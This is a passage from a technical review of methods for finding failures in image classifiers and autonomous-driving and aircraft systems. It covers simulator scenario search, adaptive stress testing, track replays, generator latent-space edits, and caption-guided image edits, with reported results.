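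The coffee mug also shows how a tester can follow up a failure. Accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues guessed that the classifier relied on the contents. They wrote a new control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and kept everything else fixed. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". Testing this guess took one researcher less than a day.

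The absolute accuracies are less reliable than these comparisons, because a single three-dimensional model can be much harder or easier to recognise than the class it represents. The classifier recognised the rendered mug, in an easy pose on a plain white background, 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for real photographs of mugs. It recognised the rendered lemon 100% of the time, compared with 76% for photographs.

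### Scenarios and safety rules

A driving system makes a series of decisions, and one wrong label may do no harm. Testers therefore check each run against a safety rule instead of a correct label, and count the run as a failure if the system breaks the rule at any point. They can also edit how other cars and people move.

*Scenic* (Fremont and Yue, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing such spaces. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, along with constraints that every scene must meet. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic and produce a different jam on each run. A later paper, also titled *Scenic* (2020), added behaviour over time. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses this to make a badly parked car pull out in front of the car being tested. Writing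 Scenic programs takes some skill, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes do it.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit for searching these spaces. It picks settings, runs the simulator, checks the safety rule and stores the result, and it can use earlier results to choose the next settings. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied it to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They found conditions that took the aircraft far from the centreline or off the runway, traced the failures to distinct causes, and removed several of the failures by retraining the network.

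A simpler scenario shows how the scoring works. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops halfway and then goes on. Their Scenic program varied three things: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The safety rule was

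G(dist > 2.5 m)

where dist is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian, and G means "at every moment". The score of a run is its smallest distance minus 2.5. A run whose closest approach is 2.23 metres scores −0.27 and is a failure, while one at 4.05 metres scores 1.55. The score separates a near miss from a wide berth, which a plain pass or fail would not do. VerifAI ran 1,294 cases and about 2% broke the rule. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the settings and the failures that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

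*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels at which testers describe scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. "A pedestrian hesitates while crossing" is a functional description, and choosing a value for each of the three numbers gives a concrete one.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash. An oncoming car can swerve across the line at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely way to reach a failure:

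maximise p(u₀ | s₀) × p(u₁ | s₁) × … × p(uₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in F

- sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, such as the positions and speeds of everything in it.
- uₜ is the disturbance at that step, meaning everything the search controls, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace.
- p(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of that disturbance in that state, according to a model of the environment.
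- F is the set of failure states, for example all collisions.

The program now looks for the most probable run that ends in failure, instead of the run with the highest loss. Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward. Each step earns log p(uₜ | sₜ), because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, and any other run receives a penalty equal to how far it was from failing. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a simpler method that may be easier to optimise, which subtracts a multiple of the run's probability from the quantity that an ordinary search minimises.

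Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. The driving program treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and stops behind them, but it ignores anyone still on the pavement. Each step of the simulation goes as follows:

1. The search chooses six numbers for the pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity.
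2. The simulator moves the pedestrian and passes the faulty measurements through a filter to the driving program.
3. The driving program brakes or accelerates.
4. The simulator reports how unusual the six numbers were and whether the car has hit anyone.

The search receives no penalty when the pedestrian walks straight on and is measured without error. A disturbance two standard deviations from the expected value carries a penalty of log 3, or about 1.1. A run with no collision carries a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.

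In one version, the pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane. The lowest cost of any collision the search found is 62, because the pedestrian has to veer towards the car. In another version, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away, and the cost drops to 1.7 because walking almost straight ahead is enough to cause a collision. Walking the extra 2 metres takes about 1.4 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers about 16 metres, so the driving program reacts much later. The car is at fault in the 4-metre version, and the remedy is to make it monitor the pavement. In the 2-metre version, the pedestrian is at fault, and the developer learns nothing about how to improve the car. Koren and colleagues propose restricting F to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

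They also compare a neural-network search with a tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. They report that the neural-network search needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but they had multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that factor, the tree search took about 4.9 million steps in the 2-metre version and only 18,500 in the 4-metre version, while the neural-network search took 800,000 in each.

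Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method often finds unavoidable failures and keeps rediscovering the same types. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider variety of failures.

The method has also found faults in a system that developers were preparing for use. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18% rate measures how well the search finds failures and is little evidence of how dangerous the system is. A later prototype had a near mid-air collision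 in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters when nearly six million were simulated without such a search.

With three aircraft, the search found 25 near mid-air collisions in 100 encounters. In some, each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

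"Most likely" here means most likely according to the model of the environment, which can be wrong. Some of the failures involved a pilot suddenly diving towards another aircraft. Real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that makes this blunder less likely, but the simulator did not include these alerts. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no failure, a collision may still have been possible. Later in their textbook, Kochenderfer and colleagues cover reachability analysis, a formal method for working out which states a system can reach.

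### Replaying simulated failures in the real world

A failure found in simulation may be caused by an inaccuracy in the simulator. A hammer rendered with the wrong shine, or a virtual pedestrian that reflects too few laser pulses, could cause an error that a real hammer or pedestrian would not. Researchers can check this by physically rebuilding the simulated scene and running the same system on it.

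Alcorn and colleagues worked in the other direction. They collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 got wrong and posed their three-dimensional models to match. Where the photograph looked unusual for ImageNet, the classifier also got 98.3% of the renders wrong. It got nearly all renders in random poses wrong too, so this figure is weaker evidence that the failures carried over than it seems. Where the photograph looked ordinary, the classifier got about 45% of the renders right, so many of those failures did not carry over.

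Leclerc and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They made a 3D model of a real studio room and, for each of several objects, chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then placed the real objects in the same positions, using a phone app to help align them, and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the render in 85% of cases. Chance agreement would have been about 50%, because the classifier failed on half of the renders. Results matched less often for metal objects such as the hammer and drill, probably because reflections are hard to reproduce.

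For whole vehicles the evidence is thinner, and the reason is cost. Fremont and colleagues took the hesitating pedestrian to a test track in California, of which they had built a detailed virtual copy. A Lincoln saloon running Apollo, an open-source driving system, approached a dummy on a motorised platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. The team chose two cases that were unsafe in simulation (F), three that were safe but close to unsafe ones (M), and two that were comfortably safe (S). Distances are in metres, and anything at or below 2.5 breaks the rule:

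| Case | Closest approach in simulation | Closest approach in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

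Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of the other cases were safe (93.3%). The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run. But the eight runs came from only two settings of one scenario, so 62.5% is a rough figure and may not hold for other kinds of failure.

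The distances agreed much less well than the verdicts. On the track, the distance in case M2 ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand from a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each run five more times with the measured settings. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths of the car still differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

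Even the five simulations within one run differed, although they used identical settings. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Rerunning a simulation at a failure's coordinates may therefore not reproduce the failure, so a tester should run each case several times before calling it fixed.

Even when a test is unsafe both in simulation and on the track, the causes may also differ. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to find the causes. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it had kept switching between giving way and going ahead. A better renderer might change how often the detection failure appears in simulation, but it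 would have little effect on the switching.

However realistic the simulator is, a search also cannot find failures along a dimension that nobody has built into it. The classifier's sensitivity to coffee was discovered only because someone had written a control for the coffee. In *SEFAR*, which edits images from cars and Mars rovers instead, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) write that newer systems combining a simulator with an image generator produce more realistic and varied scenes, but that the simulator's parameters still limit what these systems can explore.

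## Edits along directions learned by image generators

A tester who has no simulator setting for hair length or fur colour can vary them with an image generator instead. Developers train a generator on photographs of one kind, such as faces, until it can turn a random list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image of that kind. The set of all possible latent vectors is the generator's latent space. StyleGAN, the generator most of these testers use, usually takes 512 numbers and can produce a face with more than three million pixel values.

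A small change to the latent vector changes many pixels together, and can make the hair longer, the face older or the background darker. The image usually still looks natural, because the generator was trained until a second network had difficulty telling its images from real photographs.

Edits along these directions can change the correct label, which a small norm bound would prevent. A face is equally plausible with or without glasses, so a search against a classifier that detects glasses can change its answer by removing the glasses.

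### A list supplied by the user

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ZOOM that needs no labelled test images. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors, with matching images and phrases close together. The user first lists some attributes. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, these might include "green eye", "vertical pupil" and "pointed ear".

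The program turns each attribute into a direction, which is a fixed set of amounts to add to the generator's numbers. For glasses, it takes CLIP's vector for "a face with eyeglasses" and subtracts the vector for "a face". It then uses a table to convert this difference into changes in StyleGAN's style space, a later stage of the generator with several thousand numbers. To build the table, a program adjusts each of those numbers in turn and measures how CLIP's vector for the image changes. ZOOM sets the weakest entries in each direction to zero to avoid unrelated edits.

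The search generates a random image from a style vector s and edits it along all the directions at once:

x̂ = G(s + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N)

G is the generator, dᵢ is the direction for attribute i, scaled to length 1, and wᵢ is the strength of that edit, which can be negative. The search adjusts only the strengths. It minimises

L = α · L_target + β · L_struct + γ · L_attr

where α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

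- L_target is small when the classifier gives the opposite of its first answer. If it first gave "dog" a probability of 0.1, the search aims for 0.9.
- L_struct penalises changes to the overall structure of the image, such as its contrast, background and shapes.
- L_attr penalises a change in CLIP's own verdict on the thing being classified. For a glasses detector, this discourages the search from adding or removing glasses.

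This loss does not use the correct label. ZOOM tries to flip the classifier's original prediction, so a flip is a failure only if that prediction was correct and the edit preserved the label. ZOOM uses CLIP in place of the oracle. For *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, 34 people compared originals with edits and agreed in 88–94% of cases that the edit had preserved the label.

To rank the attributes, Luo and colleagues run the search on one attribute at a time and average the change in the classifier's probability. For example, if editing the pupils raises the probability of "dog" from 0.10 to 0.70 on one cat and from 0.05 to 0.45 on another, the sensitivity score is the average of 0.60 and 0.40, or 0.50, even though the classifier still labels the second image "cat". The score therefore measures how much an attribute influences the classifier's output, not how often editing it causes a mistake.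 The published charts also rescale the scores for each classifier, so even a very robust classifier can have a tall bar.

The cat-and-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are common in cats and rare in photographs of dogs. A glasses detector was most sensitive to bushy eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows are in the same part of the face as the frames. To check such rankings against a known answer, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on 10,000 young faces with bangs (hair over the forehead), 10,000 older faces without them, and only 100 each of young faces without bangs and older faces with them. ZOOM ranked bangs first. A search with AttGAN, a face editor trained on labelled attributes, also ranked bangs first and gave the other attributes lower scores than ZOOM did.

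### A direction found without a list

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the user's list. Its method, UMO, starts with a random direction in the style space, applies it to many generated images, and adjusts every number in it to flip the classifier's answers. As in ZOOM, other terms in the loss preserve the image's structure and CLIP's predicted class. Another term keeps the direction small. Because the same direction has to work on many images, it reflects a weakness of the classifier rather than a peculiarity of one face.

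A classifier can have several weaknesses, so UMO trains several directions together. For each image, it updates only the direction that works best on that image, which lets the directions specialise. Against one gender classifier, four directions corresponded to raising contrast while changing skin tone, increasing exposure, adding a smile, and removing a smile.

UMO looks for words to describe an edit only after finding the edit. It subtracts CLIP's vector for the original image from its vector for the edited one, then compares the result with the corresponding difference for each phrase on a long list written by the language model GPT-4. For "lipstick", that difference is the vector for "an image of a face, lipstick" minus the vector for "an image of a face". UMO picks the best match first, then lowers the scores of candidates that resemble those it has already chosen. Without that adjustment,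 the top five matches for one lipstick edit were lipstick, full lips, lip gloss, wide lips and bleeding lips.

Wang and colleagues planted biases in three classifiers, using the same unbalanced sampling as ZOOM's test. UMO ranked the planted attribute first by a clear margin for the gender classifier ("smiling") and the glasses detector ("lipstick"). For the age classifier, it ranked "brown hair" first and the planted attribute, bangs, second. Wang and colleagues explain this as a second, genuine bias, because 85.82% of brown-haired people in CelebA, their dataset of celebrity photographs, are labelled "young". That figure is hard to interpret without the share of all CelebA faces labelled "young". The edit to the bangs may also have changed the hair colour.

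They also removed the terms of the loss one at a time. Without the CLIP term, the search against the gender classifier changed the gender of the face, since that was the easiest way to change the classifier's output. Whether the images UMO reports are real failures therefore depends on how accurately CLIP identifies the label.

On a cat-and-dog classifier, UMO picked the same six attributes from 88 candidates whether it used StyleGAN or a diffusion model, a generator that builds an image by removing noise in steps. ZOOM also picked four of them: eye colour, vertical pupils, dark fur and pointed ears. The other two were long whiskers and a collar, which were not among the eight attributes in Luo and colleagues' own test of a cat-and-dog classifier. The agreement is encouraging, but all three runs relied on CLIP and would share its errors.

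### Who supplies the vocabulary

With ZOOM, the user supplies the vocabulary, and anything missing from the list goes untested. Luo and colleagues measured how often the search flipped two classifiers as they added attributes to the list:

| Attributes on the list | Age classifier | Big-lips classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin, pointy nose | 61.95% | 83.47% |
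| The same, plus beard | 72.08% | 90.07% |
| The same, plus smiling | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| The same, plus lipstick | 90.96% | 94.07% |

The age classifier withstood the search on 38% of images when the search used five attributes, but on only 9% when it used three more words. A user who stopped at five attributes would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

UMO uses a vocabulary supplied by GPT-4 only to name the edits it finds. If a word is missing, the search can still find the edit and show it in pictures, but the written diagnosis will use the nearest word available. For example, the full list in Wang and colleagues' appendix has 18 hairstyles but omits bangs, which a shorter table in the main text includes. With the appendix list alone, UMO could not have named the bangs bias, one of the three that its developers had planted.

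A second experiment also shows how much the user's list can leave out, because resistance to edits along a few named directions did not carry over to edits along others. Luo and colleagues retrained an age classifier on ZOOM's images. It then kept its answer on 97% of images when they attacked it with ZOOM for 25 steps. Wang and colleagues retrained an age classifier in the same way but attacked it with UMO, and it kept its answer on only 9% of images, and on none after 100 steps.

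Neither method can find a failure that depends on something the generator cannot produce. A generator trained only on cows in pastures is unlikely to put one on a beach, whatever the user types. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN struggles with images unlike those it was trained on. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, add that no tool exists to determine which combinations of attributes a given generator can produce. A search that finds no failures may therefore have missed some because the generator could not produce the images that would reveal them.

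### Entanglement

Moving along a direction in latent space often changes more than the intended attribute, a problem known as entanglement. For example, *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) reports that pushing a face without glasses further towards "no glasses" generally makes the person look younger.

A direction for one attribute tends to change others too, mainly because the attributes occur together in the training photographs. People with glasses are older on average, and *SC2GAN* (2023) finds few men with lipstick or women with beards among StyleGAN's faces. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, argues that some of this entanglement is unavoidable in the generator's input, because the input has to match how common each combination of attributes is in the training data. StyleGAN therefore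 adds an intermediate latent space without that restriction, which reduces the entanglement but does not remove it.

Entanglement can produce a false diagnosis. Suppose a tester adds glasses to faces to see whether an age classifier depends on them, and the edit also adds wrinkles. The classifier rightly gives an older age, but the tester concludes that it is biased by glasses. Luo and colleagues used CLIP to measure how much each of five attributes changed when ZOOM edited one of them. The intended attribute always changed most, which they call reasonable disentanglement. But when their figures are added up, the unintended changes make up 56% of the total for a moustache classifier and 53% for an age classifier. Some of the unintended change may be noise in CLIP's scores.

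Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to separate the attributes mathematically. People rated 5,000 generated faces, and for each attribute the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the face's style vector. The model's weights give the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, because the directions for hair and gender were not perpendicular.

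The remedy, orthogonalisation, subtracts the part of one direction that lies along another. In a latent space with only two numbers, the direction for masculinity might be (0, 1) and the direction for longer hair (0.8, −0.6). One step towards longer hair then lowers the masculinity score by 0.6. Removing the second component leaves (0.8, 0), which no longer affects that score. The search has to move 25% further to get the same change in hair, because part of the original direction has been removed. Orthogonalisation works only for attributes that somebody has rated, and only as far as the linear models are accurate.

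Even after this step, edits that lengthened men's hair often also added beards. The researchers therefore had people rate every edited image too, and used a regression to estimate the effect of each attribute with the others held constant. Across both stages they collected about 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total.

The results changed the explanation for the errors of two gender classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues had trained. On photographs of members of parliament, both made most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all mattered. Hardly any light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so errors due to short hair looked like errors due to dark skin. The natural repair would then be to add training images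 of short-haired women and long-haired men, not simply more images of dark-skinned women.

But entanglement may also have concealed biases in this study. Lengthening men's hair did not increase the classifiers' errors, and Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the beards accidentally added by the edits made those men easier to classify. They also noticed, after the ratings were complete, that turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. If the classifiers used earrings as a cue, this would have reduced their errors on dark-skinned women. The finding that hair length matters is therefore more secure than the finding that skin colour does not.

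### Latent search and text-guided editing since 2025

ZOOM and UMO both predate 2025, and newer methods for general photographs mostly use other generators. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rapid shift in work on counterfactual images towards diffusion models and related flow-matching models. Many of these accept written instructions, so a tester can edit almost any photograph without training a generator for that kind of image. LANCE (2023) was an early example of this approach. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses text-guided editing to find and reduce biases in classifiers. It reports that editing existing photographs preserves their details better, and improves the classifier more, than generating new ones from a description.

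Text guidance has not solved entanglement. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested one text-guided editor and found that its edits depended heavily on the prompt's wording and often changed the person's identity.

Latent search is also still used for narrow kinds of image. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses StyleGAN2 for medical images because its latent space is well organised. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) changes one of StyleGAN's 9,088 style numbers at a time, and cites a disentanglement score of 0.75 for the style space and 0.54 for the intermediate space. A vision-language model then judges whether the edit changed the thing being classified, using the original image, the edited image and a map of the difference. The method doesn't need a list of attributes written in advance.

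Chen and colleagues tested two glasses detectors with accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17%. Of the edits that strongly reduced confidence, 21% were unrelated to glasses for the first detector and 67% for the second. The first reacted to features such as eyebrow height and clothing, and the second to lighting and face width. These shares may be too low, because Chen and colleagues count an edit as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses, even when it also slightly changes the eyebrows.

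## Edits to images described in words

A caption such as "a brown cow standing in a green field" names only a few of the things in a photograph. If a program changes "green field" to "beach" and edits the photograph to match, the tester already has a description of the change. Pixel searches give no such description, a simulator needs a control for every property, and ZOOM needed a list of attributes from its user. With captions, a language model can propose the edits and a text-guided editor can apply them to almost any photograph.

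A search over captions will miss details that people rarely put into words, such as a slight tilt or an odd reflection. It also relies on an image generator to turn the new caption into a picture, and generators often change more of the image than the edit to the caption describes.

### Changing one thing in a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, combined these tools to test classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their program takes each test photograph through five steps:

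1. A captioning model writes a description of at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one thing in the description: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photo may become a painting). Prabhu and colleagues trained it on about 600 examples of such edits.
3. A filter discards any edit whose wording is too close in meaning to the correct label, because such an edit may change the label itself.
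4. A diffusion model makes the new picture. The program first works out the noise from which the generator would reproduce the original photograph, then starts from the same noise with the new caption. For part of the run it also reuses the original's attention maps, which link words to regions of the image, so that the layout stays roughly the same.
5. A second filter compares CLIP's vectors before and after the edit. It keeps the picture only if the image has moved in roughly the same direction as the caption.

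Prabhu and colleagues used photographs from 15 classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings. The figures are percentages classified correctly:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| The same photographs, reconstructed by the generator | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| One random word of the caption replaced | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
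| LANCE edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

The reconstructed photographs, which went through the same generator with their original captions, serve as a control. Accuracy on them hardly changed, so the generator's rendering alone does not explain the drop. For ResNet-50, the LANCE edits lowered accuracy far more than random word changes did. For CLIP, random word changes caused a drop about three quarters as large as the LANCE edits did.

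The findings about single classes are more useful than the average drop of four to eight points. For each class, the program grouped similar word changes and ranked the groups by how much they changed the probability of the correct label. Moving a seat belt from a car to a bus changed ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" by 31 percentage points on average. In one image, of a woman sitting in the back seat, the probability fell from 96% to 20%. Changing a colour in pictures of howler monkeys, such as the colour of the leaves around them, changed the probability of the correct label by 40 points on average. The averages for single classes ignore whether the probability rose or fell and, like ZOOM's scores, are not failure rates.

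In the best-known example, ResNet-50 gave "dog sled" a probability of 53% for a photograph of huskies pulling a sled across snow. After an edit turned the huskies into schnauzers, "dog sled" dropped out of the top five labels, so its probability was below 0.3%. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to reveal this failure, since few people photograph schnauzers pulling sleds.

But the classifier's new answer was "standard schnauzer", and the picture does contain schnauzers. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, although many show several things on its list. The answer is a failure by the benchmark's rules, but a person might call it a reasonable description. The edit still shows that whether the classifier names the sled or the dogs depends on the dogs' breed.

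### Descriptions as hypotheses

LANCE proposes a change and then looks for errors. A year earlier, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, had worked in the opposite direction. They collected errors first and then looked for a description that would produce more of them. For a label y, they wanted a caption z such that

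P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

The left side is the classifier's failure rate on pictures generated from the full caption, and the right side is the rate on pictures generated from the label alone.

For the label "fly", the program generated pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. It grouped these errors by predicted label and visual similarity. A captioning model then described a group of flies misclassified as bees, using four short sentences about a sharply focused fly on a yellow flower against a blurred green background. To test this description as a hypothesis, the program generated new pictures from it and measured the failure rate. Finally, it tried each sentence separately and dropped adjectives, which left "it is on a flower".

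Wiles and colleagues counted only serious errors, which they defined by where the classifier's top three labels fall in a hierarchy of categories. They chose one particular wrong label for each class and generated pictures until 20 had received it:

| Prompt | Any serious error | The chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee, 0.0014% |
| Fly, on a flower | 4.11% | Bee, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence, 0.00047% |
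| Crayfish, in a net | 6.31% | Chain-link fence, 1.73% |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard, 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard, 0.0032% |

The classifier mislabels crayfish in a net as chain-link fences about 3,700 times as often as it does crayfish in general. The ratio is so large mostly because the baseline error rate is tiny, and measuring that rate took 4.3 million pictures. It matters more that the classifier made this error on nearly 2% of the netted crayfish.

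Testing the description on new pictures guards against chance findings, as the similar test by Rezaei and colleagues did. But new pictures from the same generator do not rule out a mistake by the generator, which may sometimes draw a bee when asked for a fly on a flower. Wiles and colleagues estimate that it draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, more than any of the three baseline failure rates in the table.

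They therefore tried two other generators and also collected 30 real photographs for each of four searches, requiring every photograph to show the right animal. In the photographs, the number of flies labelled as bees rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, which could easily be chance. The number of crayfish labelled as chain-link fences rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net. This result is better supported because the error also became more common with both of the other generators, rising from zero to four of 30 pictures with one and from four to 16 with the other.

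The classifier's failure rate on generated images is a poor estimate of its failure rate in use. It failed on 8% of real ImageNet photographs of flies but only 0.48% of generated ones, probably because the generator draws more typical flies. The generator also draws some rare variants too often. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9% of the generated crayfish were.

The search also missed a stronger failure. When Wiles and colleagues wrote their own prompt for a Persian cat walking in snow, the rate of serious errors was 8.15%, and "snow leopard" was five times as common as with the green background. The generator rarely puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt asks for it, so the program had little chance of finding this failure from the first round of pictures.

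Many of the failures transferred to other models. In a larger run, the researchers collected 12,332 generated images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Models first trained on a much larger photograph collection failed on 39–53%.

### Compounding edits over three rounds

Goldilocks, a method by Sivakumar and colleagues, makes up to three changes to each picture, whereas LANCE makes one. After each round, it keeps the change that lowered the tested model's performance the most. It starts from a fixed caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and a language model, GPT-6 Luna, writes ten variations. Each variation adds another subject to the scene, changes an adjective that describes the dragonfly, or changes the context, such as the setting or the weather.

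A second language model calculates each caption's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its wording is. The program discards captions with a perplexity above 80, meaning that each word was on average harder to predict than a choice among 80 equally likely words. It then generates one picture from each remaining caption, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. In the paper's example, the detector rejects a picture in which the dragonfly is hardly visible against a turtle.

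The surviving pictures go to a surrogate model, a ResNet-50 in the main experiment. The program picks the picture with the highest loss:

x̂* = the x in X that maximises L(Fₛ(x), y)

X is the set of pictures that passed the detector, Fₛ is the surrogate and y is "dragonfly". In the example, the first winning phrase is "against a blurred pond background", and the next ten captions must include it. The second round adds "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" and the third adds "perched on a porcelain teacup".

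The perplexity filter removes awkward or garbled sentences, but it can let through a fluent sentence that describes an impossible scene, as it did with the planets. After the first round, the instructions to the language model also call for a "highly distinct element" that will distract from the object, and they no longer specify that edits be physically plausible.

In two sets of runs, average accuracy across four ImageNet classifiers was 74–77% after one round, about 49% after two and 24–32% after three. Added subjects lowered accuracy more than new adjectives or contexts did, and nearly as much as a mixture of all three. Goldilocks took 1.7 minutes per image for three rounds, compared with 19 minutes for LANCE's single edit.

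Pictures chosen to make the ResNet-50 surrogate fail also lowered the accuracy of eight stronger classifiers, and Sivakumar and colleagues got similar results with each of five other surrogates. Models trained to withstand pixel attacks or changes of style did no better than an ordinary one.

The program keeps a question about an image only if the answer is a physical object that the detector can confirm. For example, it keeps "Which animal is this?" for an image of a cow, and the edits may then add a crown to the cow. It drops questions about colours, counts and positions because the edits could change their answers. The reported fall of about 23% for vision-language models therefore covers only questions whose answer is a physical object.

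Sivakumar and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers failed because the pictures were synthetic. They generated plain pictures from the unedited caption, "a photo of a" followed by the label. Accuracy on these stayed within 1% of accuracy on real photographs, or rose, so being synthetic does not by itself explain the failures. But a dragonfly on a teacup among planets is harder to generate than a plain picture of one dragonfly. Wiles and colleagues note that generators make more mistakes when a prompt describes several objects in a complicated relation. Some of the loss at the third round may come from small or badly drawn dragonflies that still passed the detector.

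#### Edits that every surrogate found hardest

Some added elements were unusually damaging whatever the original object was. Sivakumar and colleagues counted the images for which all six surrogates chose the same edit as the hardest. They then tested three further models, never used as surrogates, on those images and on the other variations of the same starting image at the same depth:

| Added element | Images on which all six surrogates agreed | Change in the three other models' accuracy, in points |
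|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloon | 569 | −11.9 |
| Telephone booth | 166 | −9.4 |
| Ceiling | 78 | −3.0 |
| Chandelier | 114 | −2.4 |
| Room | 353 | −2.2 |

This comparison is stronger evidence about a single edit than the overall drop in accuracy is. The alternatives came from the same generator and had the same number of additions, so neither synthetic rendering nor a crowded caption explains the difference.

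It is less clear why balloons are so harmful. ImageNet has a class for balloons, so a classifier may be naming the other large object in the picture, as with the schnauzers. A scene with a hot-air balloon is also likely to be a wide view, in which the labelled object is small. Recording the classifiers' answers and how much of the picture the labelled object filled could separate these explanations.

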